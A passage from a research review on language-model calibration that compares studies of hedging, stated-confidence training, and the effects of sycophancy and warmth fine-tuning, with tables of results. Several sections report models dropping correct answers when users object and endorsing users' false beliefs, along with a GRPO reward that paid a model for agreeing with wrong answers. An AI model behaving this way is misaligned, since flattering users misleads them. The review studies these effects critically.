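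Eikema and colleagues score a whole model with the conditional mean faithful generation score (cMFG). They sort the model's responses into ten bins by confidence, average F within each bin, and then average the bins with equal weight. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) notes that the calculation leaves out questions the model declines to answer.

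A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5, because F then equals the confidence in each bin. Other models whose wording is unrelated to their confidence can score higher, although Eikema and colleagues treat 0.5 as the score of all such models on the basis of this case. For example, a model that wrote "possible" after every answer, with a decisiveness of 0.5, would score 0.75 if all ten bins contained answers.

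### What changed after training

Eikema and colleagues trained three models on 5,654 questions from PopQA, many about obscure people and works. The table gives cMFG on 932 other PopQA questions.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for hedges | FUT, interweave | FUT, postfix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (8B) | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 (13B) | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

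The best of these scores are only slightly above the 0.75 that a model could get by hedging every answer with "possible", but the trained models did vary their hedges. The interweave version of OLMo 2 (13B) called 34% of its answers "impossible" and fewer than 2% "certain". Assigning the same mix of hedges to its answers at random would have given a cMFG of about 0.63 (taking each hedge at the middle of its range), so the actual 0.78 is good evidence that the hedges followed the model's confidence. The gains also carried over to two other sets of trivia questions, Natural Questions (0.76) and TriviaQA (0.77).

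The model's wording is less convincing than its score. Readers will take "It is impossible that X directed the film" as a denial, when the model is giving X as its best guess. The GPT-5 judge needed instructions to treat such sentences as low-confidence answers.

Accuracy fell slightly. In the interweave version of OLMo 2 (13B), it dropped from 23.6% to 21.9% on PopQA, from 44.7% to 41.4% on Natural Questions and from 66.1% to 65.7% on TriviaQA. To see whether the answers had shifted, Eikema and colleagues drew 20 responses per PopQA question from this model before and after training and grouped them by meaning. They then computed the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in each group's share of the responses. If training changed the shares in the director example from 60%, 30% and 10% to 50%, 40% and 10%, the distance would be 0.10.

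With only 20 samples per set, two sets can differ by chance. An unchanged model that splits evenly between two answers would show a distance of about 0.13 between two sets of 20. To account for this, Eikema and colleagues used the distance between two sets from the untrained model as a baseline, and the distances after FUT were close to it. The postfix version shifted the answers less than changing the prompt did. They ran this test on only one model and one dataset, and the automatic grouping matched manual grouping only moderately (an adjusted Rand index of 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement).

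A later test of FUT had mixed results. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained two other models with FUT and compared it with their own method on ten datasets. They used a revised cMFG that depends less on how a model's confidence is distributed.

| Model | Revised cMFG | Accuracy | Brier score of sample agreement |
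|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B), before → after FUT | 0.60 → 0.66 | 31% → 31% | 0.33 → 0.29 |
| Qwen3 (8B), before → after FUT | 0.54 → 0.67 | 55% → 38% | 0.31 → 0.41 |

FUT clearly changed Qwen3's answers. One possible reason is that training on one-sentence trivia answers made the model less likely to work through harder problems, such as the mathematics problems in the ten datasets. FUT competes with Liu and colleagues' own method, so they may not have found the best settings for it. Still, the result shows that training can damage a model's answers even when the training set is meant to preserve them.

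### ConfTuner and honest numbers

FUT needs no answer key, because it never asks whether an answer is right. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, trained models to state a percentage after each answer and used the answer key directly. Their method reads the model's probabilities for the tokens 0 to 100 at the point where it writes its confidence, rescales them to add up to 1, and applies the loss

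L = Σ q(i) × (y − i/100)²,

where q(i) is the probability of stating i% and y is 1 if the model's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. This is the Brier score of each possible statement, weighted by how likely the model is to make it.

To see why this loss rewards honesty, suppose an answer has a chance η of being right and the model states p. The expected loss is

η(1 − p)² + (1 − η)p² = (p − η)² + η(1 − η).

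The second term doesn't depend on p, so the model does best by stating η. If it has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for 90% and 0.30 for 100%. Because the full loss is a weighted average of such penalties, it is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number nearest to η. The linear bonus in Leng and colleagues' reward correction instead favoured the ends of the scale. But the loss can't give a model the ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model without that ability would minimize the loss by stating its average accuracy every time.

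ConfTuner trained on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, which require several facts to answer. The table averages results over HotpotQA and four other test sets. The average accuracies were calculated from the scores on each set.

| Model | ECE of stated confidence, before → after | AUROC, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.277 → 0.108 | 0.59 → 0.67 | 59.8% → 57.5% |
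| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 0.378 → 0.287 | 0.62 → 0.69 | 56.7% → 56.1% |
| Ministral (8B) | 0.439 → 0.188 | 0.52 → 0.68 | 53.9% → 53.3% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) and discrimination both improved, but the size of the improvement depended on the model. On HotpotQA itself, Llama's ECE fell from 0.480 to 0.041, while Qwen's fell only from 0.631 to 0.421. A loss that is lowest when stated confidence matches the chance of being correct therefore doesn't guarantee that training will produce well-calibrated confidence.

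For Llama, Li and colleagues also compared ConfTuner's trained numbers with P(True). P(True) had a much worse ECE (0.343) but almost the same AUROC (0.669, against 0.674 for ConfTuner), so most of ConfTuner's gain was in calibration.

Some of the improvement carried over from confidence stated in numbers to confidence stated in words. Li and colleagues asked the Llama model to express its uncertainty in its own words, then had GPT-4o convert the wording into percentages. ECE fell from 0.191 before training to 0.148 after, and AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.68.

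Reinforcement learning can use the same principle. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave a right answer with stated confidence p a reward of 2p − p² and a wrong one −p², which equals one point for a right answer, minus the Brier penalty in either case. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. When they compared the model's token probabilities before and after training, the change was concentrated at the confidence digit, and the probabilities of the reasoning tokens hardly changed. This is fairly direct evidence that training can correct stated confidence without much effect on the rest of the response. In a separate comparison, SFT on confidence labels lowered accuracy from 24.5% to between 21% and 22.4%.

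### New subjects and new question formats

In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) tested how far such training transfers. Like Eikema and colleagues, they sampled ten answers per question and measured how much the answers agreed. They then found how often answers with that level of agreement were right, and trained the model to state that accuracy, with a little random noise added. If answers with 80% agreement were right 35% of the time, the target was about 0.35.

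The table shows results for GPT-4.1-mini after training on a mixture of MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), school maths and trivia. The bottom three rows cover subjects it did not train on.

| Test | AUROC, before → after | ECE, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 → 0.67 | 0.61 → 0.04 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.53 → 0.77 | 0.75 → 0.06 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 → 0.86 | 0.42 → 0.08 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.10 → 0.18 |
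| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.23 → 0.18 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.33 → 0.20 |

Discrimination improved on every test, but ECE improved much less on new subjects and got worse on TruthfulQA. The selection of questions may explain both ECE results. Steyvers and colleagues removed many questions that the model answered the same way all ten times from both the training and test sets, leaving mostly hard ones. This probably inflated the initial errors in the top three rows. It may also have taught the model to state confidence levels that were too low for TruthfulQA, where it was right about 80% of the time. Llama 3.1 (70B)'s ECE on TruthfulQA also rose, from 0.08 to 0.18.

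Training on one subject was riskier. After training on trivia alone, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on the maths questions fell from 21% to 6%.

A model that has learned to report one kind of confidence well may be no better at a closely related judgement. Steyvers and colleagues trained another copy to choose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. This didn't improve the confidence it stated for single questions, and training on single questions didn't improve the comparisons. Training GPT-4.1-mini on both tasks improved both, and lowered ECE on medicine and law to 0.15. Llama, however, did slightly worse on comparisons after training on both tasks than after training on comparisons alone.

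### Faithful hedges that are still miscalibrated

These experiments suggest that fine-tuning on wording doesn't have to damage calibration if the wording in the training data depends on the model's own uncertainty. Rewarding confident wording instead teaches the model to sound sure however uncertain it is. Even a model trained to express its own uncertainty can sound sure when it is wrong, because that uncertainty may not match its accuracy.

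A model's stated confidence can be both faithful and calibrated only when the agreement between its samples matches its accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 90% agreement between its samples and gets 60 of them right. If it calls every answer "very likely", its faithfulness score is perfect, but its stated confidence is 30 points too high. Stating 60% instead would make it calibrated on these questions but lower its faithfulness to 0.70.

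Steyvers and colleagues measured this difference by training GPT-4.1-mini on raw agreement, as FUT does, without converting it to accuracy. ECE was 0.31 on MMLU-Pro, 0.37 on maths and 0.23 on trivia, compared with 0.05, 0.04 and 0.08 with the conversion. The model had learned to report its agreement, which overstated its accuracy. AUROC was about the same either way.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, defend faithfulness as the more achievable goal, because a model can detect its own uncertainty without being able to detect whether its answer is wrong. They call the confident errors that remain "honest mistakes", but a user who acts on one is still misled. They also point out that uniform hedging can be calibrated on average, which is a fair objection to judging hedges by ECE alone.

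Ordinary chat training probably makes such mistakes more common, since the tuned models that Huang and colleagues tested often repeated the same wrong name when sampled again. FUT would label many of these answers "likely" or "certain". Eikema and colleagues started from models that had gone through SFT but not preference training, so their results don't show how often this would happen in a finished chat model.

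Converting agreement to accuracy would correct much of this, but it requires questions with known answers. The TruthfulQA result suggests those questions should also be about as hard as the ones users will ask.

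## Training a model to agree with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, distinguish two forms. A model may pick option B because the user wrote "I think the answer is B" next to the question, or it may give a right answer and then drop it when the user objects. In both cases accuracy falls, and the model becomes overconfident if its confidence doesn't fall too. Training a model to agree could also affect its calibration on questions where the user has expressed no opinion. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, ran the most direct test of this and found no statistically significant change in calibration.

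### Three versions of Qwen3-8B

Sahoo compared the original Qwen3-8B with two fine-tuned copies. The paper calls the original the base model but also describes it as instruction-tuned, and Qwen publishes the pretrained-only version under a separate name. The original is therefore best understood as an ordinary chat model.

Sahoo trained one copy with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 3,000 TriviaQA questions with correct answers, as a neutral control, and the other with group relative policy optimization (GRPO) on the same questions. In each GRPO prompt, the user proposed a wrong answer and asked the model to agree. Each wrong answer came from another question in the set, so some were absurd. For example, one prompt had the user say they were pretty sure that Keanu Reeves had painted *The Dance Class*.

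A reply scored +1 for agreeing with the wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for anything else, which Sahoo describes as hedging. It also received a bonus equal to the share of 11 listed expressions of certainty, such as "definitely" and "no doubt", that it contained, up to a maximum of 0.5. One expression added about 0.09, and reaching the maximum took six. Training ran for 750 steps, which covered the questions twice with four replies to each prompt. Both copies were trained with LoRA.

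Sahoo then tested all three models on the same 1,000 MMLU questions in maths, biology, physics, world history and moral scenarios. Sahoo measured confidence as the highest probability after applying the softmax to the logits of the letters A to D alone, and calculated expected calibration error (ECE) using 11 bins with equal numbers of answers.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE (95% interval) | Maximum calibration error |
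|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.6% | 0.097 (0.075 to 0.126) | 0.199 |
| Neutral SFT | 53.9% | 0.099 (0.081 to 0.130) | 0.213 |
| Sycophantic GRPO | 54.9% | 0.103 (0.082 to 0.135) | 0.223 |

The sycophantic model's ECE was 0.006 higher than the original's (p = 0.38). If training had made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large 38% of the time. Against neutral SFT, the gap was 0.005 (p = 0.41). This is a null result, although the paper's title includes the word "collapse". Sahoo acknowledges that the difference isn't significant and uses "calibration collapse" to mean where the trend might lead with more training.

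The paper also points to the steady rise in maximum calibration error across the three models. But that measure depends on a single bin of about 91 questions, and the models' order changed on an 800-question subset, where the original model had a maximum error of 0.279 and the sycophantic model 0.254.

The null result is consistent with a small effect in either direction. If the errors in the two ECEs are independent, the intervals are consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.03 to a rise of about 0.04. That rules out a rise as large as the one of about 0.20 that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found in the smaller Qwen3 (4B) after ordinary chat training. Sahoo estimates that 5,000 to 10,000 questions would be enough to detect a true difference of 0.006, but this looks too optimistic, since the paper's own intervals imply about 70,000 for a test of this kind. Both models answered the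 same questions, so a paired test would probably need fewer, but Sahoo's test shuffled their results together as if the questions were different.

### Matrix scaling

Sahoo next used 200 of the questions to fit matrix scaling, which mixes the logits of all four options, and tested it on the other 800. The size of the correction in the table measures how far the fitted matrix was from one that leaves the logits unchanged. The first ECE for neutral SFT is calculated from the paper's reported 64% reduction.

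| Model | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling | Size of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.101 | 0.060 | 0.84 |
| Neutral SFT | about 0.103 | 0.037 | 1.05 |
| Sycophantic GRPO | 0.107 | 0.042 | 0.94 |

Sahoo concludes that scaling leaves a "structured residual" in the sycophantic model and can't fully undo the harm done by the reward. This holds only when the sycophantic model is compared with the neutral SFT model. The original model, which had no sycophancy training, had the highest ECE of the three after scaling. Contrary to the paper's introduction, the sycophantic model didn't need the largest correction.

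Even the gap between 0.042 and 0.037 may be due to chance. With 800 questions in 11 bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured ECE of roughly 0.04 by chance, so this test can't reliably distinguish either fine-tuned model from a perfectly calibrated one. In Sahoo's favour, the sycophantic model also had the higher ECE when 10%, 15%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the questions were used for fitting, and at 50% the gap was 0.066 to 0.040. The order was reversed at 5%. These splits all reuse the same 1,000 questions and the same two trained models, so their results are far from independent.

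### What the experiment could have missed

Sahoo doesn't report whether the trained model had become more sycophantic, which is the study's biggest gap. Before training, the model corrected the user in two of three sample prompts. The paper reports no such check after training, and instead offers the rise in training loss, from 0.00007 to 0.016, as evidence that the model's behaviour was shifting. GRPO's rewards are relative to the group's average, so they largely cancel out in the loss, leaving mostly the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The rise therefore shows that the model changed, but not that it agreed with the user more often.

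The reward may not have taught agreement very well, because it worked by matching words. A reply counted as agreement if it contained the planted answer or a word such as "right" or "agree", unless it also contained a listed sign of disagreement such as "wrong" or "actually". This rule would give +1 to "That's not right, it was Degas" and −1 to "Yes, you're actually right". When the user proposed Keanu Reeves, the model replied that he was an actor and suggested Edgar Degas. Sahoo says such corrections earned −1, but the excerpt in the paper contains none of the disagreement words. It would have earned +1 if it spelled the planted name as the prompt did, and +0.2 if not.

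A second problem is that the MMLU questions contained no user opinion. A model could be perfectly calibrated on plain questions but adopt whatever answer the user proposes, with 95% confidence. Its ECE would be zero on this test but 0.95 with users who are always wrong. Sahoo's result therefore applies only to whether the damage spreads to plain questions, not to calibration in the situation the model was trained for. The experiment also measured only answer probabilities. The bonus for wording that sounds certain is more likely to affect stated confidence, as the reward for high confidence scores did in the experiments by Leng and colleagues.

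Neutral SFT is also an imperfect control because it differed from the sycophantic training in method, learning rate and length (about 94 steps, compared with 750). Even a significant difference between the two copies could have come from GRPO itself. A GRPO run that rewarded correct answers, with the same prompts and number of steps, would have been a better comparison. The experiment also used only one model and apparently one training run per condition, so the results don't show how much ECE would vary between repeated runs.

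Sahoo attributes the null result to training that was too weak. The original model resisted agreeing, and GRPO can only reinforce what a model already produces, so if all four replies to a prompt correct the user, there is no agreement to reinforce. Sahoo proposes 10 to 15 passes over the data, or SFT on replies that endorse the wrong answer, so that every example shows agreement. This explanation is plausible, and SFT would probably make the model much more sycophantic. But SFT would also train the model on thousands of false answers, which could lower its accuracy and damage its calibration even if sycophancy had no effect. A fair test would need a control model trained on the same false answers without a user proposing them.

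### Confidence after the user objects

Several studies have tested the calibration of existing chat models when a user disagrees with them, but without training the models to agree. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked three models factual questions and then tried to talk them out of their answers. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, had the user say that the answer was wrong and name a different, incorrect one. Both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, so their results can be compared. Answer likelihood here is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities.

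| Confidence measure | ECE before → after, Zhang and colleagues | ECE before → after, Tran | AUROC before → after, Tran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer likelihood | 0.24 → 0.33 | 0.23 → 0.41 | 0.85 → 0.63 |
| Stated confidence | 0.44 → 0.58 | 0.50 → 0.38 | 0.56 → 0.73 |
| P(True) | 0.31 → 0.38 | 0.22 → 0.20 | 0.85 → 0.86 |

The two studies agree only on answer likelihood, which became less well calibrated in both. The same happened in all nine combinations of model and dataset that Zhang and colleagues tested, with ECE rising by 4 to 20 points. In Tran's experiment, calibration worsened mostly because accuracy fell. When the user objected, the model swapped right answers for wrong ones, which lowered accuracy from about 59% to 44%, while average answer likelihood rose by only 0.02.

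The fall in the ECE of stated confidence in Tran's experiment is misleading, because the average gap between confidence and accuracy widened slightly. The model was already underconfident before the objection, stating 28% on average when it was right 59% of the time. Afterwards it stated 10% and was right 44% of the time. P(True) was much more reliable. When the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one, P(True) fell by 0.85 on average, so anyone who checked it would have caught most of these errors. This is encouraging, but it comes from one model and about 200 questions, and Zhang and colleagues found that the ECE of P(True) rose in eight of their nine combinations. The studies used different messages and scored answers differently, which may explain the disagreement.

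Tran also tested the objection and the user's proposed answer separately. When the user stated a wrong answer without saying the model was mistaken, 77 of 200 answers changed from right to wrong. When the user said "I think that's wrong" and gave no alternative, 71 did. Only 30 changed when the message combined an objection with a wrong answer, so results for one wording of a challenge may not carry over to another.

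Newer models resist such pressure much better. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) added a wrong claim from a supposed expert to 1,302 MMLU questions. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 72% to 18%, and the probability it gave the right option fell by 0.51 on average. For GPT-4.1, accuracy fell from 78% to 76% and the probability by 0.01, while GPT-5's accuracy barely changed (92% to 93%). The paper's ECE figures for different kinds of response can't be right. It gives an ECE of 0.044 for a group of GPT-4 answers that were all wrong, but ECE in such a group equals average confidence, and the paper puts GPT-4's confidence in its wrong answers at about 95%.

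### Recalibrating for users who are often wrong

Someone who knows how often users are wrong can adjust a model's confidence to match. In *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024) used Platt scaling, which fits a multiplier and an offset to labelled data. They refitted it for each mix of right and wrong user suggestions. When every suggestion was wrong, Llama 3.1 (8B) lost 16 points of accuracy on question answering and 45 points on predicting how conversations would end. But across the models tested, the Brier score of the scaled answer probabilities hardly changed on question answering and improved by about 0.10 on conversations.

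Sicilia and colleagues conclude that uncertainty estimates are generally robust to user suggestions. A simpler explanation for this result is that a model that is nearly always wrong is easy to predict. If accuracy falls from 50% to 10% and the scaled confidence falls with it to 0.10 for every answer, the Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.09, even though the confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The scaling also works only while users make mistakes at the same rate.

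Zhang and colleagues also tried Platt scaling, without giving it the conversation history. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B's ECE still rose from 0.17 to 0.29 after the user's message. They then trained a small network to estimate confidence from the model's internal states during the conversation, using labelled examples from each turn. The network's ECE after the message was 0.03. The model's internal states therefore contained information about its errors, but extracting it required training data from conversations in which users push back.

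### When a change of confidence is reasonable

In most of these experiments every user is wrong by design, so any movement towards the user's answer looks like a fault. Real users are often right, and a sensible model should treat their opinion as evidence. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.70 and B 0.30, and a user who is right 60% of the time on such questions chooses B. Bayes' rule gives

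P(A) = (0.70 × 0.40) / (0.70 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.60) ≈ 0.61.

A model that lowered its confidence in A to 0.61 would be reasoning well, but lowering it to 0.10 would give the user far too much weight. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) compared models' changes in confidence with the changes that were warranted, using advice that supposedly came from another language model of known accuracy. Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them compared with advice that agreed. Since no user was involved, this may be a general oversensitivity to contradiction and have little to do with pleasing people.

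In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of a model's shift toward a user's opinion is sycophancy. They asked models for the probability of an outcome, such as how a negotiation would end, in three versions of the prompt. One gave no opinion, one said that a third party expected the outcome, and one said that the user did. Any shift beyond that in the third-party version counts as sycophancy, because only the person holding the opinion has changed. They found such shifts across several models and tasks.

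### How training changes the response to a user's claim

Yao and colleagues compared 13 versions of open models from different training stages. For each multiple-choice question, they measured the right option's logit lead over a given wrong one, and how much that lead shrank when a user said the wrong one was correct. For example, if the user's claim reduces the lead by 1.5, the model keeps its answer when the lead was 4 but switches when it was 1.

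Chat training made these leads 2 to 20 times larger but did not make the models less responsive to the claim. When the claim came with the question, the chat models changed their answers less often than the base models, mainly because they had started out more confident. A low rate of changed answers can therefore reflect overconfidence as much as independence, and the same high confidence makes wrong answers harder to correct. Yao and colleagues note that they measured the size of the lead, not calibration.

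In conversation, higher confidence did much less to keep models from changing their answers. When the user made the same claim after the model had answered, the chat models changed between 61% and 100% of their right answers on MMLU, compared with 12% to 52% when the claim came with the question. Several changed their most confident answers nearly as often as their least confident ones. When the user only expressed doubt and asked whether the model was sure, every chat model changed its answer more often than its base version did. This tendency grew at each training stage in OLMo 2, but in Tülu 3 it was strongest after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and weaker after direct preference optimization (DPO), so preference training wasn't always the cause.

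Training can also reduce sycophancy. Atwell and colleagues used SFT and a version of DPO to teach models to update their stated probabilities by Bayes' rule. Both methods reduced the extra shift towards the user's opinion and brought the models' probabilities closer to what Bayes' rule implies from the models' own starting estimates. Like faithful hedges, updates that follow Bayes' rule can still be badly calibrated, because any overconfidence in the starting estimate carries over to the updated one.

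## Training a model to sound warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to sound warm and found that the warm versions made more mistakes, particularly when the user was sad or had stated a false belief. They didn't measure confidence in any form, so their study has no direct evidence about calibration. But if a model's accuracy falls and its confidence doesn't, its calibration changes, and their figures are detailed enough to estimate by how much.

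### Five models and 3,667 warm replies

The training data came from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. Ibrahim and colleagues sorted the conversations by type of request (such as factual, creative or technical) and sampled equally from each type, which gave them 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies. They then instructed GPT-4o to rewrite every reply in the voice of a close, supportive friend without changing its meaning or facts. They checked 50 of the rewritten replies against the originals for such changes.

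The study used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 (32B) and GPT-4o. The four open models were trained with LoRA, which learns a small correction to the weights, while GPT-4o was trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which changes all the weights. An automatic warmth score rose steeply during the first two passes over the data and then levelled off, so the main comparison is between each original model and the version trained for two passes. Human raters also found the trained models warmer.

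The test had 500 questions each from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA (a medical exam, reworded here as questions about a relative), and 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models answered in free text and GPT-4o graded the answers. On a sample, its grades agreed with one human rater's 90% of the time and with another's 86% of the time.

### More errors, especially with sad users

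Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average, after adjusting for model and question set. The rise was 8.6 points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA.

Ibrahim and colleagues then added personal remarks to the same questions. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. Across all the versions in which the user stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points.

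The study's earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), gives each model's accuracy. The table shows this accuracy before and after warmth training, averaged over the four question sets, with the models' MMLU scores for comparison.

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | Sad user with a false belief | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 70.7% → 70.5% | 71.1% → 58.1% | 66.4% → 51.4% | 63.8% → 55.2% |
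| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 78.5% → 73.7% | 78.6% → 67.1% | 71.9% → 61.7% | 83.4% → 83.3% |
| Mistral Small | 83.0% → 67.9% | 81.7% → 72.5% | 74.5% → 60.6% | 70.5% → 70.5% |
| Qwen2.5 (32B) | 82.7% → 73.0% | 81.6% → 60.8% | 76.8% → 49.3% | 81.7% → 82.9% |
| GPT-4o | 91.9% → 87.8% | 90.7% → 88.4% | 89.2% → 82.3% | 84.3% → 82.2% |

The published abstract gives error-rate increases of 10 to 30 percentage points, but on plain questions only Mistral Small's error rate rose by more than 10 points. The average extra loss of accuracy with sad users came from Qwen and the two Llama models, whereas Mistral Small and GPT-4o lost less accuracy with sad users than on plain questions.

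Some of the wrong answers might lead a reader to believe a false claim without quite asserting it. When asked whether Hitler died in Berlin or escaped to Argentina, the warm Mistral Small responded that many people believe he escaped. Its answer included a caveat that there was no definitive proof, but then cited declassified documents in support of the escape.

### Is warmth the cause?

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether something other than warmth explained the rise in errors. The warm models wrote shorter replies (734 characters on average, against 877), but their error rate was still 6.99 percentage points higher after adjusting for length. Refusals matter a little more, because the grading left out questions that a model declined to answer, except on disinformation. The two original Llama models declined about 5% of MedQA prompts, while their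 warm versions declined fewer than 0.5%, so the warm versions were graded on some questions that the originals skipped. This could explain at most about 5 points of the rise on MedQA for those two models, and hardly any of it for Mistral Small or Qwen.

As the most important control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 (70B), Qwen and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. They were lower than the warm models' in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of them. So training on these conversations doesn't have to make a model less accurate. But the cold style may itself improve accuracy, which could hide some general damage from fine-tuning. On plain questions, cold training raised the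 70B Llama's accuracy from 78% to 85%.

Asking for warmth in the system prompt, with no training, had a weaker and less consistent effect. On plain questions, accuracy rose from 78% to 83% for the same 70B Llama but fell from 83% to 78% for Qwen. When users stated false beliefs, accuracy fell by up to 12 points for Llama and 14 for Qwen, according to the published paper. The average losses over all four question sets in the earlier version are smaller, at most 3.7 points for Llama and 11.8 for Qwen.

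Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the right control is training on the original ShareGPT replies, with their tone unchanged. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations and trained three small models separately on the original replies and on warm rewrites. The table shows accuracy on the three question sets that both studies used.

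| Model | Training replies | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | None | 66% | 74% | 59% |
| | Original | 64% | 65% | 57% |
| | Warm | 60% | 65% | 56% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | None | 54% | 82% | 66% |
| | Original | 49% | 73% | 63% |
| | Warm | 45% | 76% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | None | 49% | 73% | 68% |
| | Original | 35% | 70% | 58% |
| | Warm | 44% | 71% | 59% |

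Training on the original replies lowered accuracy by an average of 6.3 points across the nine comparisons, and training on the warm replies lowered it by 5.9. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause of these drops is that the models were trained on long conversations but tested on single questions.

This objection is serious, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, tested only small models, and gave TruthfulQA and MedQA as multiple-choice tests. That setup is good at detecting general damage from fine-tuning, but less good at detecting a model that softens the truth in conversation. The cold control is still evidence that general damage was small in the larger models. Training those larger models on the original replies and then asking them open questions would probably resolve the disagreement, but neither team did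 this.

Shi and colleagues also tested factual questions wrapped in emotional messages. On TriviaQA, the emotional messages lowered accuracy by 4 points for the original Llama and 5 for a warm version, and by 4 points for the original DeepSeek-R1 and 1 for its warm version. This seems to conflict with the sadness result, but these warm models were trained on a different set of 4,803 examples, which resembled the test questions. On the three question sets in the table above, this training lowered the warm models' accuracy by less than 1 point on average. Practice on similar questions may have made up for a loss caused by warmth, but we can't tell without a neutral-tone copy trained on the same examples. Ibrahim and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply.

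### Disagreeable users in the training data

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, suggest that a model may learn compliance along with warmth because the assistant in warm training conversations nearly always goes along with the user. They rewrote the user's messages in ShareGPT conversations to be blunt and sceptical (low agreeableness, in psychologists' terms) and the assistant's replies to be warm and calming. A model trained on these conversations would see many examples of an assistant staying friendly under pressure.

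They trained four small models and measured safety. The table shows the percentage of 300 harmful requests that each model complied with.

| Model | Before training | Warm replies only | Disagreeable users only | Disagreeable users and warm, calming replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 (3B) | 38.0% | 51.7% | 18.0% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 95.7% | 56.3% | 22.3% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 40.3% | 49.0% | 35.7% | 41.3% |
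| Mistral (7B) | 60.7% | 36.0% | 32.3% | 26.7% |

The combined version complied less often than the ordinary warm version in all four models, although only the difference for Llama met the paper's corrected significance threshold. Changing only the users' messages reduced compliance further in three models, but those models gained little or no warmth. On a second set of 265 adversarial prompts, the combined version gave fewer harmful responses than the ordinary warm version in three models but more in Qwen (37.7% against 32.1%). When Cheung and Yang repeated the comparison with 1,000 mental-health conversations, the combined version did better on both tests in every model.

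The scoring is weak because a program counted any response containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as safe, and a calming style is likely to include more apologies whether or not the model refuses. The combined version also lost 1.5 to 3.9 points on MMLU.

Cheung and Yang didn't measure confidence or factual accuracy in conversation, so their result doesn't show that training on conversations with disagreeable users would protect calibration. It does suggest trying conversations in which blunt users state false beliefs and the model kindly corrects them. These would provide the warm but honest disagreement that Ibrahim and colleagues propose training on.

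### What lost accuracy implies for calibration

If average confidence stays the same and accuracy falls by 7 points, the signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) rises by 7 points. Whether calibration gets worse depends on where the gap started. The table shows this for three invented models that each give every answer the same confidence, so their ECE is the size of the gap.

| Starting model | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap | ECE | Brier score |
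|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 90% | 80% → 73% | +10 → +17 points | 0.10 → 0.17 | 0.170 → 0.226 |
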